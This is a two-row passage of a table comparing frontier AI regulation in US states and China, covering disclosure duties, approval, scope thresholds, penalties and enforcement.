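| US states | Yes, to publish a framework and follow it | It lists subjects to cover; the developer chooses the safeguards | No approval; a public report by the day of release | Mainly developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue; reach over foreign companies uncertain | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York from 2027 | Uncertain; one public allegation, no announced lawsuit |
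| China | Yes, to assess and file; a duty to guard against weapons misuse is uncertain | In detail for content, but with no test for weapons | Yes, in practice the CAC must accept the filing | Public services that can shape opinion; published weights probably not, but uncertain | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Yes for unfiled services; uncertain for weapons |
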